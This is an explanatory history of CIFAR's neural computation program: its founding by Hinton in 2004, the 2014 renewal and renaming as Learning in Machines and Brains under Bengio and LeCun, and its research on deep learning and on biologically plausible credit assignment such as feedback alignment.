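# The 2014 renewal of CIFAR's neural network program as Learning in Machines and Brains, under Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun

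## What was the program before 2014?

Learning in Machines and Brains (LMB) is a research program of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto organisation that funds long-running networks of researchers across universities and countries. Its members study how brains and artificial systems become intelligent through learning. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, founded the program in 2004 as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP) and directed it for about ten years. Around 2014 CIFAR renewed and renamed it, and two of its members, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University, took over as co-directors. The three later shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Many documents, including CIFAR's own, use the present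 name for the whole period since 2004, although the program was called NCAP until the renaming.

### How a CIFAR program works

CIFAR has no laboratories of its own. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the federal department that pays part of CIFAR's budget, described the model in an evaluation as "virtual": researchers keep their posts at their home institutions, and CIFAR brings the members of each program together two or three times a year. At these meetings, which are central to the model, members present unpublished or unfinished work for criticism by people from other disciplines, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, and CIFAR pays for the travel.

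A program's directors and advisers invite researchers to join as fellows or associate fellows. CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* lists "annual unrestricted research support" for fellows but not for associate fellows. A committee of six to eight senior scholars advises each program, and CIFAR invites a fellow to direct it. Today two people usually share that job, but Hinton ran NCAP alone.

The size of a fellow's award is unclear. CIFAR attaches no figure to the role, and the federal evaluators wrote only of "a relatively small amount". The evaluators' department, then called Industry Canada, wrote in its *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) that a federal grant of $25 million made up about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years from 2007–08 to 2011–12. Total revenue was therefore about $15 million a year. As a rough upper limit, if CIFAR had given all of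 that to its 389 researchers in 2011–12, they would have received an average of a little under $40,000 each. The grant supported the whole organisation, so it doesn't show how much NCAP cost.

CIFAR's programs run for terms of about five years, and at the end of each term CIFAR decides whether to continue them. *CIFAR completes review of four research programs* (Farrow, 2020) describes the procedure. A panel of four or five outside experts meets for two days, watches part of a program meeting, and questions the members, the advisers and both the current and the proposed leaders. The panel assesses the past five years and a proposal for the next five, and reports on the quality of the research, the leadership, the team and the likely impact. CIFAR's Research Council, a body of senior academics, discusses the report and helps the president make a recommendation to the board of directors, which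 decides. Because a renewal already requires a new plan and an assessment of whoever will carry it out, it is a natural time to change program directors.

Renewal is usual but not automatic. In the round that Farrow reported, the board closed one program out of four. The sequence was much the same for CIFAR's most recent decisions (CIFAR, 2025), but it is less certain that NCAP went through exactly these steps in its early years. The renewals do not quite fit a five-year cycle. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page lists them in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so NCAP's first term lasted about four years and its second about six. The 2008 renewal came before most of the results that made NCAP famous. The page gives only the year of that renewal, and there seems to be no public account of what the reviewers thought of the program or what Hinton proposed for the second term.

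### The founding of NCAP

Hinton's connection with CIFAR began long before NCAP. He joined CIFAR's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, when he moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, four years after the program opened. Hinton told Do (2025), in the CIFAR magazine profile *Reach 2025*, that the CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he moved. According to a profile in Toronto Life, he also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research.

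In the early 2000s Hinton approached CIFAR with an idea for a new program, and by early 2004 he was leading it, according to CIFAR's *Our Story*. Bengio and David Fleet, a Canadian AI researcher, were among those who proposed it with him. The program aimed to understand the brain from the start, ten years before "Brains" was added to its name. Its objectives, quoted by Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, were to draw on many disciplines to work out how the brain learns and interprets what the eyes see, and to use the answer to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans".

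According to Hinton and LeCun in the press article *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), most academics still took little interest in neural networks in 2004, and AI researchers were looking for shortcuts to brain-like behaviour instead of imitating how the brain works. Despite the apparently poor timing, CIFAR put in a small amount of money, which Hinton used to assemble an invitation-only group of computer scientists, biologists, electrical engineers, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, all of whom went on to senior positions in the technology industry. In 2005 the program also began to train newcomers, with a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 students. Sandusky counted more than 2,700 alumni of the school and its successors by 2024.

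### Neural networks in plain words

The doubts about neural networks had a technical basis. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them and passes on the result. Every connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The larger the weight, the more the first unit's output affects the second.

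The units are arranged in layers. In a network that recognises photographs, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last gives the answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The layers between them are called hidden layers, and each computes something more abstract than the one before, perhaps edges, then shapes, then ears and paws. Deep learning is the training of networks with many hidden layers, called deep networks.

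The pattern of activity across a layer is the network's representation of its input. In their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) used the days of the week to explain why representations matter. If a network encodes Tuesday and Thursday as very similar patterns, they will have very similar effects on everything it computes next, so what it has learned about one day carries over to the other. A neural network has to learn good representations from data, whereas in the rival tradition of AI, programmers wrote the symbols and the rules of inference by hand.

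It does so by changing its weights. In supervised learning, people have labeled the data, for example by marking each photograph as a cat or a dog. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The network might learn to reconstruct its own input, for example, and pick up regularities in the data as it does. Labels cost much more than raw data, so a method that needs few of them is attractive. It also seems closer to the way animals and children learn, since nobody labels most of what they see.

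Backpropagation is the standard way to find which weights to change. The network produces an output, and the training program compares it with the right answer to get an error. The program then works backward from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many examples, the outputs become more accurate. Researchers knew the method well in 2004 but doubted that it could train a network with many layers.

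### From the 2006 papers to the 2012 competition

Two 2006 papers removed much of that doubt, one by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, and the other by Bengio and three co-authors. Both proposed training a deep network one layer at a time before training it as a whole. CIFAR lists them at the top of the program's selected papers.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described a simple version of the method. The first layer learns, without labels, to produce activity from which the original input can be reconstructed. The second layer then learns to do the same for the activity of the first, and so on. After several layers have been trained this way, the network learns to predict labels from the top hidden layer, and backpropagation then fine-tunes all the layers together. The initial unsupervised stage, known as pre-training, lets the network learn from plentiful unlabelled data and use the scarce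 labels for the final adjustment. It also gives the weights a starting point from which backpropagation works well. The early layers may learn much structure that is irrelevant to the eventual task, but this drawback is worth accepting when computing power is plentiful and labels are scarce.

Speech recognition gave the first practical proof. In 2009 two graduate students showed that pre-trained deep networks slightly beat the best existing systems on a standard test of recognising speech sounds. Despite the small margin, several leading speech groups took up the approach. In 2010 much the same network beat existing systems on large-vocabulary speech, and by 2012 Google had a version in Android's voice search. The 2017 federal evaluation cited, as one example of CIFAR's impact, that networks NCAP members had developed were displacing a statistical method that had dominated the field for thirty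 years.

Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had built ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual competition in which programs sorted pictures into a thousand classes of object. In 2012 a deep network from Hinton's group in Toronto almost halved the error rate. According to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, the victory depended on Li's training set of more than a million labelled images and on Alex Krizhevsky's very efficient use of graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The winning program was a convolutional network, a type LeCun and others had been developing for many years, with a few additions. Computer vision researchers quickly switched from hand-engineered methods to deep learning.

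The 2006 papers led to this result somewhat indirectly. The 2012 network did not use layer-by-layer pre-training, and it learned from labels throughout. A simpler kind of unit, which passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones, had made deep networks trainable by backpropagation alone. The 2006 work mattered because it persuaded people that deep networks were worth training, and pre-training on unlabelled data later returned in language models. But the result that won over computer vision researchers came from supervised learning, and it did little to show how to learn without labels.

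### How much of the credit is CIFAR's?

In a 2014 profile in CIFAR's magazine *Reach*, Hinton said the program "was crucial" because the idea of putting the best people in contact with one another had "worked really well". *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019), another CIFAR publication, brought the remark to a wider audience. CIFAR depends on governments and donors, so it has good reason to repeat the story. The best-placed witnesses are also interested parties. Hinton, for example, had run the program and had received CIFAR's support since 1987.

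Independent evidence is harder to find. Federal evaluators warned in 2017 that most CIFAR-supported projects have several funders, and that fellows often produce their results in their main jobs, which others pay for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* (2022) added that many interviewees either help run CIFAR's programs or benefit from them. A survey used in the 2017 evaluation is relevant to Hinton's point about contact. In it, 94% named the quality of interactions at meetings among the aspects of CIFAR that had most influenced changes in members' research directions. This result is self-reported and covers all of CIFAR's programs, but it fits the view that the meetings did more than the money. None of this settles whether deep learning would have arrived much later without NCAP,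 but it seems fair to say that the program kept a scattered group of researchers who believed in neural networks talking to one another when the field had little support.

By 2013 neural network researchers were no longer short of support. Google bought Hinton's startup, DNNresearch, that year, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* biography, and large companies were already using deep networks in products. A small grant and a few meetings a year had mattered a lot to the program's researchers when few others would back them, but mattered relatively less now that technology companies were competing to hire them. The program also no longer needed to show that deep networks could work. It had made less visible progress on the other half of its 2004 proposal, how the brain learns, and its members' most celebrated success had needed more than a million labelled pictures, far more instruction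 than any child gets.

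## What changed in 2014, and what role did Hinton keep?

Only NCAP's renewal clearly dates from 2014, though later accounts tend to treat the renewal, the change of directors and the new name as one event of that year. The directors changed in 2013 or 2014. The new name was probably in use by the end of 2015, but nobody seems to have recorded when CIFAR adopted it.

### The renewal

The only source for the renewal date is CIFAR's program page, which lists 2014 as a renewal year but gives no month. The reviewers' report and the plan for the new term do not seem to be public. If the reviewers questioned the proposed leaders in 2014, as in the procedure Farrow described, CIFAR had chosen Bengio and LeCun before its board voted, so the handover and the renewal may have happened at different times.

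Most of the evidence suggests that LMB is the same program as NCAP, with a new name and new directors, so "renewal" seems to be the right word. On its program page, CIFAR gives LMB's founding year as 2004 and counts the 2008 renewal as LMB's own. Brain Canada, a foundation that funds brain research, also treats the two as one program, describing LMB in *Creating computers that work like the human brain* as "formerly known as" NCAP. However, in its *Impact Report 2024-2025*, CIFAR calls LMB the "successor program" to NCAP, as if one program had closed and another had opened.

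### The change of directors

Sources differ by a year on when Hinton stepped down. They include CIFAR's biography of Hinton, its *Impact Report*, and Hinton's biography on the University of Toronto website. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, also published a biography of each of the three winners, including Thomas Haigh's *Yoshua Bengio*.

| Source | Hinton's last year as director | Bengio and LeCun's first year |
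|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto, biography of Hinton | 2013 | no date |
| CIFAR, biography of Hinton | 2013 | no date |
| ACM, biography of Hinton | 2013 | no date |
| ACM, biographies of Bengio and LeCun | no date | 2014 |
| CIFAR, *Impact Report 2024-2025* | 2014 | no date |

The three sources that give 2013 as Hinton's last year as director probably derive from one text. Their sentences about the directorship are almost identical, and CIFAR's biography shares whole passages with the one on the university's website. Hinton presumably wrote or approved that text, so it is good evidence, but the other two copies add little. The case for 2014 is weaker because it rests on half a sentence in a report that CIFAR compiled more than ten years later.

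The dates may not conflict. Hinton could have handed over the program around the end of 2013, which would fit the ACM biographies, where he directs it until 2013 and his successors direct it from 2014. CIFAR's reporting years also span two calendar years, so someone working from its records could date a change in 2013–14 to either year. Both explanations are guesses. No source dates the start of the co-directorship later than 2014.

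### Google, Facebook and Montreal

Two of the three men had recently taken jobs in industry. Hinton worked half-time at Google from 2013, when it bought his company, until 2023, according to his University of Toronto biography. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes LeCun's May 2014 remark that Hinton "spends more time at Google than in Toronto now". Hinton also retired from teaching in 2014 to set up a Toronto branch of Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, according to his ACM biography.

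LeCun became Facebook's director of AI research in December 2013 and kept a part-time professorship at New York University, according to the Computer History Museum's *Yann LeCun*. He had been the founding director of the university's Center for Data Science since 2012 and gave up that post in 2014. Bengio stayed at the Université de Montréal. When he, LeCun and Hinton won the Turing Award, IVADO, a Montreal data science institute where Bengio was scientific director, described him as "first and foremost" a professor, in contrast to the other two.

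Hinton may have given up the program because Google took up his time, but neither he nor CIFAR seems to have said so publicly. A job in industry would also have been a reason for LeCun not to help lead the program, since he had started at Facebook at most a few months earlier. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* covers the succession in one sentence and gives no reason for it.

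There is also no stated reason for appointing two directors when Hinton had led the program alone. Having two directors was common at CIFAR by then. *How to change the world*, a July 2015 CIFAR announcement, introduced four new programs, three of which had two directors.

### When did the name change?

No dated CIFAR announcement of the new name has been found, nor has any annual report from 2013 to 2015 that uses it, so the best evidence is indirect.

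Some of the evidence suggests that the new directors took over before CIFAR renamed the program. The Computer History Museum's biography of LeCun and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun* both list him as co-director of "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception", the program's earlier name. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, gives Bengio the same title. The simplest explanation is that both men held that title for some months before the name changed.

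However, biographies are a poor guide to dates because people copy them for years without checking. Facebook only became Meta in 2021, so the old program name was still on the company's website at least seven years after the handover. Bengio and LeCun had also belonged to NCAP since 2004 and may have kept using the name they knew.

Bengio, LeCun and Roland Memisevic, a colleague of Bengio's in Montreal, organised the program's Deep Learning Summer School there in August 2015. The school's website doesn't settle the matter, because it uses neither program name. The organisers presented the school as part of a program on big data at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto.

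The earliest dated event linked to the new name is a meeting in December 2015. Brain Canada's article includes a photograph of the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau speaking there, captioned as a meeting of "CIFAR's program Learning in Machines and Brains". But Brain Canada published the article after May 2016, so the program may not yet have had that name when Pineau spoke. In the *Impact Report*, CIFAR states that the computer scientist Richard Sutton joined LMB in 2015, but it too may be using a later name. Both sources are consistent with a renaming in 2014 or 2015 but don't prove it.

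The article also appears to misdate the program's annual meeting. It places the meeting in Montreal in December 2016, during the two days before NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, but NIPS met in Montreal in 2015 and in Barcelona in 2016. The writer probably meant December 2015, in which case the photograph shows the meeting described in the text.

### Hinton after the handover

Hinton never left the program. CIFAR now lists him as a Distinguished Fellow of LMB, but doesn't say when he was appointed or what the role involves. Its separate list of the program's five advisers includes Bengio and LeCun but not Hinton. He may well have advised his successors informally, or held an adviser's title earlier, but his documented advisory post is at the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto. He became its volunteer chief scientific adviser in 2017, according to his ACM biography.

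Most of the evidence that Hinton stayed involved comes from coverage of the Turing Award in 2019. Farrow called all three winners CIFAR Fellows, and Brain Canada's *Turing Award won by 3 pioneers in artificial intelligence* described them as part of LMB. IVADO went further, saying the three were still exploring how machine learning relates to neuroscience and cognitive science, chiefly through the program. This is evidence that Hinton was a member, but it gives little idea of how often he came to meetings or how much he influenced the program's direction.

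Hinton also gave CIFAR money. CIFAR's donor list from July 2015 has separate entries for him and his employer, Google, under gifts of $50,000 to $99,999, so his gift was his own. The list combines annual gifts with multi-year commitments, all to CIFAR as a whole. It therefore doesn't show how much Hinton gave in any one year, or whether he or Google meant the money for LMB.

### Members

Brain Canada gives two figures for the size of the program under Bengio and LeCun. An article from 2016 or soon after reports 38 members "from around the globe", while *Learning in Machines and Brains*, an undated page about a completed grant, reports 41 researchers. Because the page is undated, the figures don't show whether the program was growing.

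A more serious problem with the figure of 41 is that, according to the grant page, these researchers came together "to examine what consciousness is and how it comes about". That was the subject of a different CIFAR program, Brain, Mind & Consciousness, which CIFAR launched in 2015. Its first directors were Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale of Western University in Ontario, and the Brain and Mind Institute's *BMI Annual Report 2015* lists Goodale as co-director.

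The rest of the grant page is clearly about LMB, since it names Bengio and LeCun as co-directors and describes computers that recognise faces and understand language. Somebody at Brain Canada probably took the opening sentence from a description of the consciousness program. The figure of 41 researchers comes from that sentence and may count members of the other program, so 38 is the safer figure.

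Sutton, of the University of Alberta, was the best-known arrival of these years. CIFAR dates his fellowship to 2015. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and finding out which bring reward, and he received the Turing Award for that work in 2025. His field was a useful addition to a program whose greatest success had depended on labelled pictures.

Other members were applying deep learning to medicine, which Brain Canada called a new research direction for the program. One group in Montreal worked on medical images and on predicting how individual patients would fare, and another group tried to predict complications after surgery. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues used brain scans of people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease. Only some of their training data had labels.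 Brain Canada reported that the predictions were 83 per cent certain, which presumably means that 83 per cent of them were correct.

The program also became more public. According to Brain Canada, in 2015/2016 it opened its school to people from universities and industry around the world and held the largest deep learning summer school until then. In May 2016, CIFAR and the bank RBC held a panel in Toronto on how AI might disrupt finance. Brendan Frey, a senior fellow from the University of Toronto, was among the speakers. More than 500 people attended, and others watched online.

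### Brain Canada and Inria

Two outside organisations supported the program in these years. The first was Brain Canada, which CIFAR's 2015 list includes among the donors of $10 million or more. The money came through the Canada Brain Research Fund. That total covers Brain Canada's support for all of CIFAR, which had at least one other program on the brain. Brain Canada's grant page confirms that some of its support went to LMB but doesn't give the amount. Brain Canada still called itself a partner of LMB when the Turing Award was announced in 2019, but has since marked the grant as completed.

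The second was Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. In 2015 CIFAR listed it among donors of $200,000 to $499,999, well above Google. CIFAR didn't record which program the money was for. LMB is the most likely recipient, since Inria works on computing and is now the only partner CIFAR names for the program. It is unclear how much of the money reached LMB or when the partnership began.

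## What did the new agenda ask about learning in machines and brains?

Without CIFAR's plan for the new term, the closest things to a research agenda are short descriptions written for general readers in the few years after the renewal. They are much more about building intelligent machines than about understanding the brain. CIFAR's current description gives the two goals equal weight.

### Early and later wording

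The earliest description of the program under its new name is probably a McGill University news item by Kathryn Jezer-Morton about Joëlle Pineau joining it. The item is undated but likely from 2015, since Pineau became a fellow that April and spoke at the program's meeting in December. Jezer-Morton wrote that CIFAR was working toward computers with "nuanced decision-making capabilities". Pineau researched algorithms that make good decisions when their information is incomplete or wrong, with uses in robotics and health care.

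Brain Canada described the goal as "computers that think more like us", able to hold a casual conversation or extract meaning from huge databases. In both descriptions the brain is a source of ideas for engineers, and neither lists understanding the brain as an aim.

The researchers' interests were broader than that. CIFAR later said in a press release that one of the main motivations for founding the program was the question of whether brains learn with algorithms like those of deep learning. Brain Canada also counted Bengio's work on that question among the program's results. The early descriptions may have left the question out because talking computers were easier to explain to the public.

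The "two key thrusts" on CIFAR's current *Learning in Machines & Brains* page are to use neuroscience and cognitive science to understand learning in machines, and to use machine learning to understand brains and cognition. The topics include reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning, credit assignment, memory, and their counterparts in the brain.

CIFAR probably added the two thrusts to its program page after the 2025 renewal, because an older copy of the page lists that renewal but doesn't mention them. That copy also had a section on the social effects of AI, including privacy, accountability and transparency, which has since been removed. Other parts of the agenda are older. By 2024, CIFAR was promising to go back to basic questions instead of pursuing short-term technological advances, and Hinton's 2004 objectives included the second thrust's aim of working out how the brain learns.

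### What Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expected in 2015

*Deep Learning*, a review article that the new directors and their predecessor published in *Nature* in May 2015, is a better guide to their thinking. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) thanked CIFAR for support, but they surveyed the field and did not present the article as a plan for the program.

The new agenda centred on representation. The 2015 paper "Deep Learning", by LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, illustrates the problem with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost no pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A good representation has to ignore the pose and preserve the small differences between the animals.

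Learned representations also extend to new cases. A network with *n* features that can each be on or off can represent 2ⁿ combinations (1,024 for ten features), including ones it did not see in training. Early neural translation systems turned a whole English sentence into one list of numbers and generated the French from that, yet they already competed with the best existing systems. LeCun and colleagues thought this result cast doubt on the view that understanding a sentence requires symbols and rules of inference.

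In their 2015 review "Deep learning", LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that, despite the recent successes of supervised learning, they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term", because it is closer to how people and animals learn. LeCun held this view strongly. His 2015 talk at BayLearn, a machine learning symposium, was listed in the program as "The path to AI requires us to solve the unsupervised learning question".

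For language, that expectation has held up very well. By the time of *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 lecture, the leading language systems learned first by predicting missing words in ordinary text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the answers. According to the lecture, it works better than labels alone because text, sound and video contain far more information. A label that picks one of *N* categories carries at most log₂(*N*) bits, which is about ten bits for the thousand categories of ImageNet. Developers still begin training large language models this way, then add human feedback and reinforcement learning.

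Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. The three researchers expected recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to improve by learning to attend to selected parts of a text. Attention did become essential, but in transformers, a design that largely replaced recurrent networks. Video was also harder than text, because a program can list every word that might fill a gap but not every way a scene might continue. In 2021 the researchers still called representing those possibilities "essentially an unsolved problem". Language models are also trained on vastly more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't explain how people learn from so little.

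### Credit assignment

Both thrusts depend on credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to an error and so how it should change. Engineers have a very good solution in backpropagation, but neuroscientists don't know how the brain solves the problem or whether it uses anything similar.

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording explained the difficulty, starting with the crudest method. A network could change one weight slightly, check whether the error fell, keep the change if it did, and move on to the next weight. A network with hundreds of millions of weights would need hundreds of millions of trials to adjust each weight once. Changing all the weights together is no faster, because the effect of each is lost among the effects of the others. Varying the activity of whole neurons is faster,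 since a network has far fewer neurons than connections, but it is still slow. These methods are attractive as theories of the brain because each connection needs only local information and a single signal for overall success, and the brain has chemicals that seem able to broadcast such a signal.

Backpropagation is much faster because it calculates the contribution of every weight in one backward pass. Let Wₗ₊₁ be the table of weights from layer *l* to the next layer, aₗ the total input to each unit in layer *l*, and *f* the function that turns a unit's input into its output. The error signal δₗ measures how much the final error would change if the total input to each unit rose slightly. The program calculates it from the error signal of the layer above:

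**δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)**

The superscript T means that the program uses the same weights in the opposite direction, so each unit adds up the error signals of all the units it feeds, weighted by the strength of each connection. ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and f′(aₗ) is the slope of *f*, which measures how sensitive each unit was to its input. To update a weight, the program multiplies the receiving unit's error signal by the sending unit's output and by a small number, the learning rate, then subtracts the result from the weight.

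The term Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the main obstacle to backpropagation in the brain. A computer can read a weight from memory and use it in either direction, but a synapse, the junction between two neurons, mostly carries signals one way. An error signal would have to return through other synapses, whose strengths would have to stay matched to the forward ones as learning changed both. Nobody knows of a mechanism that would copy strengths between separate synapses. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and it was one reason many of them long dismissed backpropagation as a theory of how the brain learns.

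### Learning with random feedback

Timothy Lillicrap, who now co-directs the program, found with three colleagues that the weights may not need to match. Their method, feedback alignment, appeared in a 2014 preprint and then in *Nature Communications* in 2016. It replaces Wₗ₊₁ᵀ with a matrix of fixed random numbers, B, and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

A small network shows why this can work. An input of 1 passes through a weight w₁ = 0.5 to a hidden unit, and then through w₂ = 2 to the output. The units pass on their input unchanged, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the target is 3, the output error is −2. Backpropagation multiplies this error by w₂ to get −4 for the hidden unit, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it raises w₁ by 0.4. Feedback alignment multiplies the output error by a fixed number *b* instead of w₂.

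| Feedback to the hidden unit | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, using w₂ = 2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 1.89 |
| Feedback alignment, b = 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 1.47 |
| Feedback alignment, b = −1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.63 |

With b = 1, the network learns more slowly but in the right direction. With b = −1, the first step makes the output worse. If the steps are small, w₁ keeps falling until it is negative. The update for w₂ doesn't use *b*, so it is still correct. Because the hidden unit's output is now negative, raising the final output means lowering w₂. Eventually w₂ becomes negative too, which gives it the same sign as *b*, so the feedback moves w₁ in the right direction. The output falls to about −1.7 before it rises again, and the weights settle near −2.57 and −1.17, whose product is 3.

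The forward weights adapt to the random feedback. In larger networks, the feedback helps as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true error signal, and Lillicrap and his colleagues found that learning tended to reduce the angle between them. Random feedback trained their network to read handwritten digits about as well as backpropagation did, with the network misreading 2.1% of test images in a standard set, compared with 2.4% when the same network used backpropagation.

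### Other proposals and harder tests

In *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (2015), Bengio and four colleagues listed several difficulties besides matching weights. Real neurons communicate in brief spikes, for example, and backpropagation needs precisely timed forward and backward phases. It is also unclear where the brain would get the right answers.

Their proposal started from the observation that synapses tend to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken when the order is reversed. They showed that this pattern could arise from a simple rule in which each weight changes in proportion to the sender's activity and to how fast the receiver's activity is rising or falling. If feedback from other layers pushes neurons toward better activity, the same rule reduces the network's error. The feedback connections learn to reconstruct the activity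 of the layer below, so they don't have to copy the forward weights. The experiments were mostly unsupervised, and the network was demonstrated on an easy task, generating handwritten digits and filling in missing parts of them. Bengio was co-directing the program at the time, and Brain Canada reported this kind of research as one of the program's results, though without naming a paper.

To explain where the right answers come from, Marblestone and colleagues suggested that the brain generates its own training goals, which differ between regions and change as a child grows. A region that recognises faces might first learn from a crude built-in rule, such as looking for two dots above a line, and later use signals from other regions to learn expressions. This also qualified the hopes for unsupervised learning, because they saw no reason to expect a general-purpose method, however powerful,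 to learn what people need to know in the order they need to know it.

The most discouraging evidence came from Bartunov and colleagues, who tested several of these methods on harder images in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). They avoided the usual convolutional design, in which units that process different parts of an image share the same weights, because the brain has no obvious way to share weights. The alternatives came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits but fell behind on small colour photographs. On ImageNet, backpropagation got about 71% of its first guesses wrong, feedback alignment about 93%, and the best version of target propagation, a method related to Bengio's, about 98%. Even the backpropagation result was poor by the standards of the time, partly because of the restricted design. The paper's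 clearest link to the program is that Hinton, Lillicrap and Blake Richards, now a fellow, co-wrote it.

Those results counted against particular methods more than against the whole idea. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout, Lillicrap and colleagues used the activity of the neurons to train the feedback weights to match the forward weights, without copying them. Their networks performed nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. Weight transport is no longer a strong reason to rule out something like backpropagation in the brain, but showing that the brain works this way is much harder. Richards made the same point about an earlier simulation in which neurons with separate compartments learned across several layers. He told CIFAR that "it can't tell us exactly what our brains are doing", only that the idea deserved experiments.

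### Has neuroscience helped AI?

A common objection to the program's first thrust is that recent progress in AI came from larger networks, more data and better engineering, and owed little to neuroscience. Some of its best support comes from people who want the two fields to work together. Marblestone and colleagues, one of whom now co-directs LMB, acknowledged that the mathematics of optimisation had guided many of the major developments, and saw "little obvious connection to neuroscience" in the improvements to training methods. Richard Sutton, who joined LMB in 2015, went further in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods which exploit growing computing power had repeatedly outperformed attempts to build in human ideas about how minds work.

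Zador and colleagues gave the opposing case in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They argued that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI and could do so again. They thought AI research had concentrated too much on language and games, and proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to move and act in the world as skilfully as a real one. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve such skills. Bengio, LeCun, Lillicrap, Kording and Richards were co-authors, so the paper is good evidence of what people in the program believe, but it was also a call for more investment in their own field.

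The historical part of their argument is sound. Artificial neural networks began as models of nerve cells, and LeCun and colleagues traced two kinds of layer in convolutional networks directly to two kinds of cell in the visual system. But AI borrowed most of these ideas decades ago, so they don't show that newer findings about the brain have helped much. Progress since 2023 has come mainly from scaling up and further training language models. That is little evidence of whether neuroscience would help with physical skills, but it shows how far AI could advance without new help from brain research.

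*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) reports a more direct, though limited, test. It compared networks that differed only in their top-down feedback, the signals that higher layers send to lower ones. This feedback turns the responses of lower units up or down while the network processes sights and sounds, but doesn't carry errors for learning. With connections modelled on the human brain, the network relied more on vision than on hearing, as people tend to. The journal's editors and reviewers called the benefits for learning and robustness "modest but meaningful" and the evidence solid, but found only partial support for the broader claim that such feedback patterns can predict behaviour. The study's visible connection to LMB is its senior author, Richards.

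The second thrust has stronger evidence. LeCun and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and to a convolutional network. Activity in the network's upper layers explained half of the variation in the responses of groups of 160 neurons in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. More recently, CIFAR reported that Richards and Joel Zylberberg, another member, had led a workshop on "neuro-foundation models". These would learn from large collections of brain data, much as language models learn from text, and adapt to new experiments with relatively little extra data.

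## What became of the program and its two directors?

CIFAR renewed LMB in 2019 and again in 2025. Its directors are now Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind, who have both worked on how brains might solve credit assignment. Of the two former directors, Bengio chairs the advisory committee and LeCun is an adviser. Since 2023, they have publicly disagreed about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity.

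### The renewals of 2019 and 2025

The 2019 renewal was part of a wider overhaul. That April, in *New portfolio, new opportunities*, CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein (2019), presented 13 programs for the next five years. Four were new, so LMB must have been among the nine that Research Money described as renewed or continuing. Bernstein cited LMB as his latest evidence that CIFAR's model works, since Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had just won the Turing Award.

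Bernstein also wrote that CIFAR was moving to pairs of co-directors, one man and one woman, in all its new programs and a growing number of existing ones. LMB didn't adopt this arrangement. Bengio and LeCun still led it at about that time, according to a CIFAR press release, and everyone known to have co-directed it since is a man.

On 13 March 2025, CIFAR announced that its board had renewed LMB for another five years, the program's fifth term. The plan is to build brain-inspired models that work at large scale, develop foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks), and bring industry and universities closer together.

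One of CIFAR's criteria in these reviews is whether a program still needs its support. CIFAR hasn't published what the reviewers concluded about LMB, but it's reasonable to ask, since several members work for companies with far larger research budgets. The strongest reason for CIFAR to fund the program may be its research on brains, which those companies have less reason to support.

### When LeCun and Bengio stepped down

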